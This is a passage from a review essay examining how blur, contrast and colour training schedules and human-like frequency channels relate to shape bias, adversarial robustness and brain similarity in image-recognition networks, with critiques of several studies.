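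They point out that young infants see little colour, which makes the grey condition more realistic. But colour vision matures faster than acuity, and the colour networks were more accurate than the grey ones with or without blur. Early blur therefore helped a network that lacked colour, a useful cue.

The schedule's details also fit the analogy with infants poorly. In one version σ fell by the same amount in every epoch, and in the other it fell quickly at first. The frequency at which a blur halves the amplitude is proportional to 1/σ, so under the steady decline it takes 25 epochs to double, 12.5 more to double again and about 6 more to double a third time. Most of the sharpening therefore comes late. Jinsi and colleagues note that the faster initial decline is closer to the roughly linear improvement of human acuity, but the steady decline worked at least as well in the first experiment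 and better in the second.

### Blur that never goes away

Jang and Tong gave up the schedule and kept a fixed mixture of clear and blurred pictures throughout training. Their reason is that blur is a permanent part of human vision. Only the centre of the retina sees sharply, and objects nearer or farther than the one in focus are blurred. They trained eight convolutional networks on grey ImageNet pictures in three ways:

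- The standard networks saw only clear pictures.
- The weak-blur networks saw 69% clear pictures, 21% with σ = 1 pixel and the rest with stronger blur, in proportions estimated from recordings of people's eye movements during everyday tasks.
- The strong-blur networks saw equal numbers of pictures with σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

Strong blur shifted the tuning of the networks' units toward lower frequencies and raised the networks' shape bias to over 60%, still well below the human 96%. Weak blur raised shape bias only slightly. The strong-blur networks also predicted activity in the early visual areas of people and monkeys better than the standard networks did. With ordinary pictures, they showed no clear gain for the monkeys' higher areas, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex.

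Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of image degradation, including several kinds of noise that were absent from the networks' training. Strong blur did not help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. Fog and low contrast either leave the relative strength of coarse and fine structure roughly unchanged or weaken the coarse structure, so a preference for low frequencies helps little with them.

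In most of the networks, blur training also made single units respond to a wider range of frequencies, particularly in the middle layers. In the masking experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, networks with a higher shape bias tended to have narrower channels. A single unit's tuning and a whole network's channel are different measurements, but the blur-training result is another reason to doubt that a narrow channel produces shape bias.

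The networks' errors also became slightly more like human errors. Wolff and colleagues note that the error consistency of these blur-trained networks stays well below 0.2, far lower than that of the much larger OpenCLIP when tested on blurred pictures.

### A schedule for acuity, contrast and colour

The most detailed imitation of infant vision comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and turned them into a schedule for filtering training pictures. In the main "balanced" version, each epoch stands for two months of life. The filtering has three parts.

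For acuity, they blur the picture with

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

where w is its width in pixels and x is acuity as a fraction, with 1 for normal adult vision. In a 224-pixel picture, an acuity of 20/600 gives σ = 9 pixels, which halves the amplitude at about 5 cycles per image. Normal vision gives 0.3 pixels, which is hardly any blur.

For contrast sensitivity, they delete every frequency component whose power is below a threshold:

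Tₜ = P_max · β · (1 − Cₜ) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here t is the simulated age in months, P_max is the power of the picture's strongest component, and Cₜ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly the threshold falls. If β is 0.0001 and Cₜ is 0, the picture loses every component with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest component's power.

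For colour, they mix a grey and a coloured version of the picture, with the share of colour rising with age.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset with three settings of the schedule. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63%. The setting that favoured accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65%. The balanced setting raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and the setting that favoured shape reached a shape bias of 90%. The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other networks, including transformers, and in networks that learned without labels.

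The paper calls this the strongest reliance on shape reported to date. Imagen had already scored higher, though the scores are not directly comparable because Lu and colleagues report medians. OpenCLIP later matched people's shape bias when images were blurred only at test time, so a high shape bias does not require a developmental history.

Better evidence of shape recognition comes from scenes whose parts are arranged to form the hidden outline of an object. A network trained on ImageNet with the shape-favouring schedule named 36% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% for the ordinary network, 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15% for GPT-4o. The comparison with the language models is doubtful. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these models to spot the shape, but in the prompt they print, they only ask for one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and don't mention a hidden shape.

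The balanced network was also at least twice as accurate as the ordinary one on strongly degraded pictures. Against one standard adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. The attack could change each pixel by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of the 4/255 limit common in other tests.

### Which ingredient mattered?

Lu and colleagues then trained networks with only some of the three ingredients.

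| Ingredients of the schedule | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

They conclude that contrast sensitivity matters most, whereas earlier work emphasised blur. Each figure comes from a single network, so the difference between 41% and 44% means little, but the jump to 73% is far too large to dismiss for that reason. Acuity and colour may also help, because all three together did better than contrast alone.

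But the contrast step also removes fine detail, because under the 1/f law the weakest components of a photograph are mostly the finest ones. In a picture that followed this law exactly, the threshold would be a low-pass filter, and dividing the threshold by four would double the highest frequency that remained. Real pictures deviate from the law, so the threshold keeps some strong fine components and removes some weak coarse ones. Lu and colleagues argue that this selection is what matters, because strong components carry the overall structure and weak ones mostly texture. Their illustration with blurred pictures supports the idea, but the ablation does not separate the effect of contrast from that of losing high frequencies.

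Blur and contrast loss also last for different lengths of time. If acuity is nearly adult after a year, most of the blur is over within the first 6 of 300 epochs. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this gives it a more lasting influence. Jang and Tong's results also suggest that duration matters, since strong blur throughout training raised shape bias to over 60% without any contrast step. A fair comparison would apply blur and contrast loss at equal strength for the same number of epochs.

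### Does the order matter?

Lu and colleagues' best evidence that order matters comes from a control network that received the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour at randomly shuffled times. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order had a markedly higher shape bias than the control. This difference is hard to explain by what the network saw last, because the natural order ends with sharp pictures, which should if anything encourage the use of texture.

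This does not necessarily contradict the forgetting in Avberšek and colleagues' gradual network, because the two experiments measured different things. A network can keep a preference for shape in sharp pictures and still fail on very blurred ones. Lu and colleagues' balanced network did keep its resistance to blur, roughly matching human accuracy as the blur increased, but it never stopped training on blurred pictures, because their standard training also blurred some at random throughout. A control trained without the random blur had a similar shape bias, but that does not show whether it kept its resistance to blur.

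### Can a training schedule stand for a glance?

A network trained on any of these schedules still takes in all frequencies at once. It may rely more on coarse structure than before, but it doesn't process that structure first. Training on a constant mix of blurred and clear pictures can produce a similar reliance.

Coarse information also has a different role in the network's training than in Bar's model. During the blurred stage of training, the network has to identify each object from the blurred picture alone, and only the changed weights carry over to later pictures. In Bar's model, the coarse view and the detail belong to the same object, and the first guess narrows the possibilities for that object only, so the guess must last until the detail arrives. The gradual network, by contrast, lost its ability to use coarse pictures as soon as sharper ones came in. Avberšek and colleagues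 acknowledge that none of their models simulates top-down processing like that in Bar's model.

People can also change which frequencies they favour far faster than networks can. In Oliva and Schyns's hybrid-image experiments, six practice pictures were enough to shift people's preference. A feedforward network acquires its preference over many epochs and keeps it until someone retrains it.

Blurred vision in infancy could still be indirectly connected to coarse-to-fine recognition within a single glance. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* considers whether early experience helps create the difference between the fast magnocellular pathway and the slower parvocellular one. If it does, blurred vision in infancy would contribute to the head start that coarse information may have in adults. Avberšek and colleagues suggest trying their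 mixed training on a recurrent network. To look for an order within a glance, researchers would have to train two recurrent networks, one on blurred pictures first and one on sharp pictures throughout, and then record which scene in a hybrid image each network identifies after every step.

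## Does relying on human frequencies make a network robust?

The developmental schedule of Lu and colleagues made networks prefer shape and also made them harder to mislead with adversarial perturbations. Results like this suggest that a network's robustness depends on which spatial frequencies it uses. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) attributes robustness to a preference for low frequencies. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian and colleagues) suggests instead that networks might become more robust if their channels were as narrow as the human channel, which runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

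### Why low frequencies might be safer

Suppose a classifier tells two classes apart by the amplitude of a single grating, with its boundary halfway between the two class averages. To flip the answer for a typical picture, an attacker has to change the amplitude by half the difference between those averages. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the required change is usually larger for a coarse grating. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for photographs in general. Relying on coarse gratings only helps if they also distinguish the classes.

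### What the spectrum of a perturbation measures

Li and colleagues tested their idea partly by analysing the perturbations. The size of a perturbation is limited, so an attack should concentrate it at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They summarised each perturbation's spectrum by its half-power frequency, below which half of its power lies.

Sensitivity to a frequency isn't the same as use of it, though. Take a classifier that computes the score

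s = Σ w_f · x_f

where x_f is the amplitude of the grating at frequency f and w_f is its weight. For a given total energy, the perturbation that changes s the most is proportional to the weights, so its power at f is proportional to w_f². But the grating's contribution to the score of an ordinary picture is w_f · x_f. Suppose that gratings at 7 and 56 cycles per image contribute equally. Under the 1/f law the finer one is an eighth as strong, so its weight must be eight times as large, and the perturbation has 64 times as much power there. Perturbation spectra therefore exaggerate the role of fine detail. They are more useful for comparing networks trained on the same kind of pictures than for describing one network.

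### Networks trained with animal brain recordings

Li and colleagues studied two networks trained partly on recordings from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. A ResNet-18 learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and to respond similarly to pictures that produced similar activity in mouse V1. A VGG-19 learned to classify greyscale pictures 64 pixels wide and to predict the responses of monkey V1.

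Besides perturbation spectra, they used hybrid images and varied the cut-off between the coarse picture and the fine one. The reversal frequency is the cut-off at which the network is equally likely to name either picture. A lower reversal frequency means the network needs less of the coarse picture to name it. The table converts both frequencies to cycles per image.

| Network | Average smallest successful perturbation | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
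|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-18, mouse recordings | 3.09/255 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 20.2 | 13.6 |
| VGG-19, monkey recordings | 2.64/255 | 19.6 | 12.0 |

Both networks became more robust and relied more on low frequencies. The mouse results fit the hypothesis better than the monkey results, where robustness rose by more than a third but the half-power frequency barely changed. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low in frequency.

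The size of the pictures in the animal experiments may explain part of the difference. The mice saw pictures about 67.5 degrees high, and the monkeys saw ones about 6.7 degrees high. Li and colleagues calculate that the typical preferred frequency of a V1 neuron was therefore 2.7 cycles per image for the mice and 16.3 for the monkeys. The low-frequency preference a network inherits from a brain may thus depend on how large the pictures were during the recordings.

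They also examined networks that other researchers had made robust without brain data. On CIFAR-10, all of these had lower half-power frequencies than ordinary networks, and the lower a network's half-power frequency, the larger the perturbations it tended to resist.

Li and colleagues imposed the preference directly by putting a fixed Gaussian blur in front of a ResNet-18 and training the network behind it. With σ = 1.5 pixels, this network was more robust to both attacks and common corruptions, such as noise, than the ordinary networks were. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the comparisons between already trained networks. But a blur layer weakens the fine detail in any attack before it reaches the network, so the result doesn't show that learning to prefer coarse structure would be enough to make a network robust.

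### Adversarial training widens the channel

The evidence that human-like frequency channels make a network robust is weaker. Adversarial training keeps generating altered pictures designed to fool a network as it trains, and teaches it to label them correctly. Subramanian and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 trained at ten strengths, from no adversarial training to very strong. With stronger adversarial training, the networks resisted attacks better but lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Their channels also became wider, moving further from the human width.

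Among the adversarially trained networks, channel width, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity together explained 66% of the variance in robustness. The more robust networks had wider channels and were more sensitive to noise at the peak. Across all 76 networks, however, Subramanian and colleagues found no significant relation between channel width and adversarial robustness.

Yet they conclude that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. They cite the link between narrow channels and shape bias, and earlier work in which making a network's first layer resemble V1 improved its robustness. Neither finding shows how narrowing a whole network's channel would affect its robustness.

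The 66% doesn't show that wide channels protect networks either. These networks differed only in how much adversarial training they had received, so anything that changes steadily with that training will correlate with robustness. The masking test can also make a less accurate network's channel look wider, so some of the widening may come from lost accuracy.

In 2023, Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks with wider channels tended to be more robust. In the introduction to *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao and colleagues report the reverse, that networks were more robust the more they concentrated on the human channel. Subramanian and colleagues only suggested this as a possibility, but the experiments by Shao and colleagues are still a useful test of it.

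### Networks guided by the human brain

The experiments build on neural guidance, which Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. Their brain scans of people looking at photographs covered too few pictures to train a classifier, so they first trained programs to predict the activity of seven visual areas, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), a late stage of the ventral stream. Each program then guided one ResNet-18, which was trained both to label pictures and to reproduce the predicted activity.

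All seven guided networks resisted attacks better than the controls. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, guidance from V4 helped more, and guidance from TO helped most. The order was the same with several other attacks, another collection of pictures and a captioning task. Some controls were guided by random signals or by the activity predicted for the wrong pictures, so the benefit depended on information about the pictures.

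In 2026, Shao and colleagues computed perturbation spectra for these networks, limiting the change in each pixel to 4/255. They used projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps like the one in the fast gradient sign method and keeps the total change within the limit. For each band, they measured how its share of the perturbation's power differed from its share in an unguided network. They then correlated this difference with the gain in robustness across ten networks, seven guided and three controls.

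| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

With ten networks, a rank correlation of 0.98 means the two rankings differ by about two swaps of adjacent networks. Taken alone, this close match strongly supports the human-channel hypothesis.

But the four correlations are not independent evidence. The shares in each spectrum add up to 100%, so when the top octave's share falls, the combined share of the other bands must rise. The correlation for 7 to 14 cycles per image is also the least secure, because its p-value of 0.033 would not be significant after correcting for testing six bands.

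### Pushing networks towards a band

To find out whether these preferences cause robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on particular bands. They used phase scrambling, which gives gratings random phases but leaves their amplitudes unchanged. At a frequency where the original phase is φ and the random one is φᵣ, the new phase is the angle of

M · exp(iφ) + (1 − M) · exp(iφᵣ)

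where M is a mask with values between 0 and 1. The original phase survives where M = 1, and the random one replaces it where M = 0. Because the phases carry most of the structure of a photograph, the network can only learn about objects from the protected band. Unlike filtering, scrambling leaves misleading patterns at the other frequencies, which should discourage the network from using them.

Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories. They scrambled 30% of the training pictures in the weak version of each condition and 50% in the strong version. For every condition and strength, they trained five networks from different random starting weights. They then attacked the networks with perturbed versions of unscrambled photographs, using seven limits on perturbation size from 1/255 to 7/255, and averaged accuracy over the limits using the area under the curve.

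| Frequencies with intact phases | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, especially in the strong version |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those that a blur of σ = 1.5 pixels preserves | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those that a varying blur preserves, as in Jang and Tong's training | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
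| All except the human channel | Lower |
| All except those below 3.5 | Lower still |

The perturbation spectra confirmed that the training had shifted the networks towards the intended bands. Shifting the networks towards the human channel still made them easier to mislead. The channel was useful to them, since damaging it also reduced robustness, but damaging the lowest frequencies, which carry coarse structure, reduced it more.

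Shifting networks towards low frequencies improved their robustness only a little for the size of the shift. For a fair comparison with the guided networks, Shao and colleagues trained two more sets of low-frequency networks from the same pretrained starting point. One set shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks had, but was no more robust than any of them. The other shifted up to four times as far and only matched the network guided by an intermediate area, LO, even though that network's preference for low frequencies had hardly changed.

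The conference abstract *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026) reports that none of the biases improved robustness, but the full paper reports a modest gain from low frequencies with phase scrambling and no gain with ordinary filtering.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the new networks represented pictures more like the brain does. They measured how differently a network responded to the two pictures in each pair from a set of 1,000, did the same for brain activity in V1, V4 and TO, and correlated the two sets of differences. Most of the frequency-trained networks were about as similar to the brain as ordinary networks. Networks in the strong varying-blur condition were slightly more similar to V1 and V4, but still much less similar than the guided networks.

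### Why the correlation misled

Guiding a network with a later brain area changes many of its properties at once. If one of those changes makes the network more robust and another shifts its frequency preferences, robustness and frequency preferences will be correlated even though neither causes the other. The seven areas also form a sequence, so any property that changes steadily along the ventral stream will correlate strongly with robustness.

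Part of the correlation may even come from the method, because Shao and colleagues used the same kind of attack to measure both robustness and frequency preferences. If a network resists fine perturbations, the attack has to put more of its perturbation into other frequencies. Robustness can therefore change the measured spectrum, whatever made the network robust.

The training experiment is much better evidence about causes, but it doesn't fully isolate the human channel. Protecting only that channel means scrambling the coarse structure, which is the strongest part of a photograph. The network therefore learns both to use the human channel and to ignore low frequencies, and the last row of the table shows that damaging low frequencies reduces robustness. The combined condition doesn't solve this problem, because each scrambled picture kept only the lowest frequencies or only the human channel.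 A better test would protect both bands in the same picture.

The blur is also milder here than in the work by Li and colleagues, because it uses the same σ of 1.5 pixels on larger images. This blur halves the amplitude at 4 cycles per image on their 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, but at 28 cycles per image on 224-pixel images.

The published formula for the human-channel mask also contains a discrepancy. It places the centre at 4.5 octaves, which Subramanian and colleagues measured from 1.75 cycles per image, giving a centre of about 40 cycles per image. In the printed formula, the octaves start from 1 cycle per image, which would put the centre at 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles per image, and the mask would cover roughly 16 to 32. This may be only a notation error, since Shao and colleagues report that the spectra rose in the intended band, but it needs checking before anyone repeats the experiment.

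Even with these reservations, the results count against the simple claim that relying on human frequencies makes a network robust. But Shao and colleagues changed only the training pictures, so the results don't rule out a benefit from building frequency tuning into the network itself. Neurons in the visual cortex are individually tuned, and this tuning may partly reflect how they are wired.

### A geometric alternative

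Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on how a network arranges pictures in its internal space. All the views of a dog, from different angles and in different light, form a cloud of points in that space. If the clouds for different categories are compact and a flat boundary can separate them, small changes to a picture are less likely to move it into the wrong category. A network that learns such an arrangement will rely more on features that are stable across views of the same object. These features may often lie at low frequencies or in the human channel, so a frequency preference could be a by-product of the arrangement.

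*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, the retitled 2025 revision of the neural-guidance paper, reports that categories became more compact and easier to separate from earlier to later areas of the human ventral stream. The guided networks also had these properties, which predicted how much robustness they gained. When Shao and colleagues guided networks with only the geometry of the categories, guidance from later areas again produced larger gains in robustness.

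That last experiment changes the geometry directly, so it is stronger evidence than another correlation, but it reproduced the pattern only qualitatively. The geometric account is also less specific than the frequency hypotheses, because it describes an arrangement that would make a network robust but does not specify which visual features produce it.

### Attacks can use any frequency

Other recent work also makes it unlikely that a single frequency band explains adversarial robustness. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from images that had fooled a network, then gradually restored them. As they did, the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rose to around 40% and then fell to 0%. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbations did most of the harm to these networks.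 For transformers, the low and middle frequencies were already harmful.

Chen and colleagues propose filtering out the harmful frequencies as a defence, but they computed the perturbations without the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the whole perturbation into the frequencies it lets through.

Low-frequency attacks work on vision-language models. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted perturbations to either low or high frequencies, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. The low-frequency attacks succeeded 79% of the time and the high-frequency ones 82%. A model that stopped using fine detail would still be exposed to low-frequency attacks.

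The relation between frequency and robustness also varies with the dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the perturbation spectra of an ordinary transformer, an adversarially trained one and a classifier built on an image generator. On ImageNet, the ordinary transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did, and it differed most clearly from the other two models in relying more on middle frequencies. This fits poorly with the idea that a shift towards middle frequencies makes a network robust, although these frequencies may not match the human channel.

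Correlational evidence also links robustness to the frequencies preferred in animal brains. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that the preferred frequencies of units in robust networks were closer to those of neurons in macaque V1. Given the results from guided networks, this similarity can't be taken as the reason for the robustness. The phase-scrambling experiment does not seem to have been independently repeated so far.

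### Blur and noise are different problems

A preference for low frequencies helps more clearly against ordinary blur or noise. Blur and white noise both affect fine detail most, so a network that can rely on coarse structure copes better with them. Li and colleagues found that the brain-trained networks improved most on high-frequency corruptions, such as white noise.

When Li and colleagues varied the strength of the blur layer, however, accuracy on corrupted pictures peaked at a moderate setting. On CIFAR-10, most of the other robust networks lay close to the blurred networks' curve, which suggests that frequency preference explains much of their resistance to corruption. On ImageNet, the networks lay farther from the curve. The adversarially trained ones relied more on low frequencies than an ordinary network but did worse on corrupted pictures, probably because they were also much less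 accurate on clean ones.

Blurring a small share of the training pictures can be enough to help a network cope with blur. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained only on clear pictures recognised about 20% of pictures blurred with σ = 2 pixels. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training pictures raised this to more than 80%. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj (2025) instead started training with strong blur and gradually removed it. This reduced a standard measure of error on corrupted pictures by up to 8.3% on CIFAR-10 and 4.4% on a 100-category version of ImageNet. Raj also reports better resistance to common adversarial attacks.

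But resistance to blur doesn't necessarily carry over to noise. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a transformer on either blurred or noisy pictures. Each version improved on the kind of picture it was trained on, with little or no change on the other. If a general shift towards low frequencies explained the gains, training on blur should have helped with noise as well.

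Blur training can also broaden the range of frequencies a network can use. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* tested networks on pictures that each contained only one frequency band. The network trained on both blurred and sharp pictures recognised objects over a wider range of bands than the others. Such a network can use whichever frequencies survive when an image is damaged, which is a different route to robustness from relying on one narrow band.

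## Can the human frequency profile serve as a benchmark?

A benchmark gives every model the same test so that researchers can compare their scores. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* proposes critical-band masking as such a test, with the human channel as the target. The test takes little money or time. Each of the 14 participants worked for about an hour and earned $20, for a total of $280, and running all 76 networks took four to five hours on a graphics processor. The test also requires only a model's answers, so it works for models whose internal calculations are secret.

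The centre of the channel varies little from person to person. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each participant separately, the centres averaged 39.1 cycles per image with a spread of 3.0, or about a tenth of an octave. The test also reveals differences between people and networks that don't show up in accuracy on ordinary photographs. For example, many networks fail under coarse noise that people can tolerate.

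The human frequency profile is less suitable for ranking models. Channel width varied much more between people than the channel's centre did. At least six networks also share identical fitted values, so ranking by channel width would produce many ties.

### Which profile is the human one?

A human frequency profile can also be measured without masking, using the contrast sensitivity function, but this describes how well people detect faint patterns, not how well they name objects. Cai and colleagues link its fall at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress each other's responses. This inhibition makes vision less sensitive to uneven lighting, which could help a model too. They attribute the fall at high frequencies, for light-dark patterns, to the optics of the eye. Models don't have these optics, so a benchmark based on the whole curve would partly reward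 them for copying a defect of the eye.

Shao and colleagues measured reliance on the human channel with perturbation spectra, which have no human equivalent. The spectra seem reliable, because the profiles were highly consistent when Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis with other perturbation sizes, another way of limiting the perturbation, and the fast gradient sign method. But agreement between attacks doesn't show that they measure the same thing as masking.

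Even the masking channel may shift with image size. For letters, the number of cycles per letter that readers use grows as the cube root of letter size. If objects follow the same rule, a channel of 28 to 56 cycles per image for a picture 3 degrees wide would move to about 42 to 84 for one 10 degrees wide. That shift is more than half the width of the channel, and because a model has no viewing distance, we can't tell which of the two bands it should match.

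### The best blur removes most of the human channel

Wolff and colleagues describe their finding that blur makes a model's errors more human as in line with the proposal to narrow networks' channels to the human width. The numbers fit together less well than that. Neither paper makes the following comparison, which is a calculation from their published values and the transfer function of Gaussian blur. With the best setting, σ = 2.5 pixels, the share of amplitude left at 28 cycles per image in a 224-pixel picture is

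H = exp(−2π² · 2.5² · (28/224)²) ≈ 0.15.

At 56 cycles per image, the remaining amplitude is about 0.04%. Under the 1/f law, only about 0.3% of the energy in the octave from 28 to 56 cycles survives. (If the blur acts on pictures 256 pixels wide, the size people saw, the amplitudes at those two frequencies are 23% and 0.3%, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The model therefore makes its most human-like errors when the blur has removed most of the band in which noise disturbs people most.

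Both results can still be correct, because Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures only for the model. The best σ shows how much detail the model has to lose before its errors resemble people's, which may be more than people ignore. For example, the model might rely on fine texture that people don't use, in the same frequency band as edges that they do use. Blur removes both, but the model's errors could still become more like people's if the benefit of losing the texture outweighs the harm of losing the edges.

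Noise and filtering also test different things. People did well on low-pass pictures in the experiment by Avberšek and colleagues, so they don't strictly need the band where noise disturbs them most. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods give different results in people and leave the issue to future work.

Viewing time also differed: it was unlimited for masking and 200 milliseconds for error consistency. A short exposure weakens fine detail, but not enough to explain a blur this strong. Contrast may matter too, because the masking pictures were faint, and faint detail is closer to the limit of what people can see.

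The size of the picture on the retina could matter most. The table shows how much of the human channel the blur would leave at three picture widths, assuming the blur represents a limit of the eye that is fixed in cycles per degree. The middle row is for a 224-pixel picture on a typical monitor with 60 pixels per degree.

| Width of the picture | Human channel (cycles per degree) | Amplitude left at its lower edge | Amplitude left at its upper edge |
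|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 9.3 to 18.7 | 15% | 0.04% |
| 3.7 degrees | 7.5 to 15 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 10 degrees | 2.8 to 5.6 | 84% | 50% |

The conflict nearly disappears if participants saw the pictures at 10 degrees of visual angle, but they would have had to sit very close or enlarge the pictures a lot. At 3.7 degrees, most of the conflict remains. Nobody recorded the viewing distance, so viewing size can't be ruled out as the explanation.

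The two measures also conflict, since a change that brings a model's errors closer to people's can move its channel further from theirs. Suppose the blurred OpenCLIP took the masking test. The noise band labelled 56 cycles per image extends down to about 40, where the blur leaves 2% of the amplitude. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, enough to halve human accuracy to about 50%, would shrink to less than 0.002 before it reached the network, so the model would probably still name the objects easily.

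### Does a match show a shared mechanism?

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that high benchmark scores are weak evidence that a network works like human vision. They distinguish prediction-based experiments, which measure how well a model predicts responses to a varied set of pictures, from controlled experiments, which change one property of the pictures to test a hypothesis. A model can predict well without sharing the mechanism, just as a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock without having gears.

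Their most striking example comes from work by Dujmović and colleagues, who placed small patches of pixels in photographs so that a patch's position gave away the category. A network trained on these photographs learned to rely on the patches. The researchers then compared its responses with those of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, using the same kind of pairwise comparison as Shao and colleagues. When the patches were in certain positions, the network matched the macaques as closely as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered photographs did, so a model can get a good brain-similarity score by relying on a shortcut.

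Scores can also depend heavily on the dataset. Bowers and colleagues examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Models' scores on its two tests for V1 correlated at only 0.42. One version of MobileNet ranked in the top 10 on one test and outside the top 110 on the other.

Part of this criticism does not apply to masking, because masking is a controlled experiment in which the researcher changes only the frequency and strength of the noise. If coarse noise disrupts a model but not people, a developer knows what to investigate. A benchmark loses much of that information when it reduces the curve to a single width. Bowers and colleagues make the same complaint about Brain-Score, which averages over conditions that the original experimenters designed to test separate hypotheses.

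Even a match across the whole curve would not establish a shared mechanism. Suppose a band-pass filter that lets through only 28 to 56 cycles per image were placed in front of a network trained to classify the filtered images. Noise outside the band would never reach the network, so its channel would look human even if it told cats from dogs by their fur. Results from trained models also support this. BEiT-V2 reached a human channel width with a shape bias far below people's, and the networks that Shao and colleagues steered towards the human channel were hardly more similar to the brain than ordinary ones.

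The published replies mostly accept that networks and people differ but disagree about the remedy. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that the mismatch grows as networks become larger and more accurate, and recommends changing how they learn. In masking tests, however, larger models tended to have narrower, more humanlike channels, so whether models are becoming more human depends on the measure.

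Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, want to keep deep learning but use tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. Slagter (2023) calls for models in which perception is active and guided from the top down. Both replies matter for a frequency benchmark because the human channel was measured while people named single objects in still pictures, and people may use different frequencies to catch a ball or find a path.

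In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) take a milder view, regarding networks as valuable scientific tools and as promising, but not yet adequate, models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They want a good model both to predict behaviour and to help explain it, and they object to ranking models on a single scale of quality. Their caution carries some weight because both worked on the model-vs-human benchmark.

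By their standard, a frequency profile is more useful for explanation than most scores. Traditional models of vision are made of parts with known functions, including spatial filters, and a measured channel constrains those filters directly. A network that reproduces the channel through millions of connections may predict the same curve without helping a scientist understand what produces it.

### How large a difference between scores is real?

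A benchmark also needs scores precise enough to tell models apart. Wolff and colleagues warn that error consistency is noisy, citing *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025). Like that paper, they estimate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and measuring how much the score changes.

A rough formula shows the size of the problem. For two observers who both see N pictures, the standard error of κ is about

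√(p_obs(1 − p_obs)/N) / (1 − p_exp).

In the earlier example, two observers are each right on 80% of the pictures and agree on 80%, which gives κ = 0.375. With 100 pictures, the standard error of κ is 0.04/0.32 = 0.125, so another 100 pictures could easily give a κ of 0.25 or 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would require about 16,000 pictures, and the model-vs-human benchmark has fewer than 12,000.

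The benchmark is more reliable than this calculation suggests, because it averages over several people and because some of the chance variation from the choice of pictures affects both models alike. OpenCLIP's gain from blurring is large and consistent, but the learned filter's further gain of 0.01 is too small to decide a ranking.

### Should a model match people at all?

Whether a human profile is a sensible target depends on what the model is for. People are not the best possible observers, so a more accurate model may need information that they don't use. Blurring, for example, made OpenCLIP's errors more like people's but lowered its accuracy. Wolff and colleagues note that models now outperform people on some kinds of image distortion. Some tasks, such as classifying tissue samples, also depend on fine texture.

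The human frequency profile is a reasonable requirement for a model of human vision. A model that fails under noise that people ignore is missing something about human recognition, however accurate it is. Matching the profile is necessary, within the limits of the measurement, but far from sufficient.

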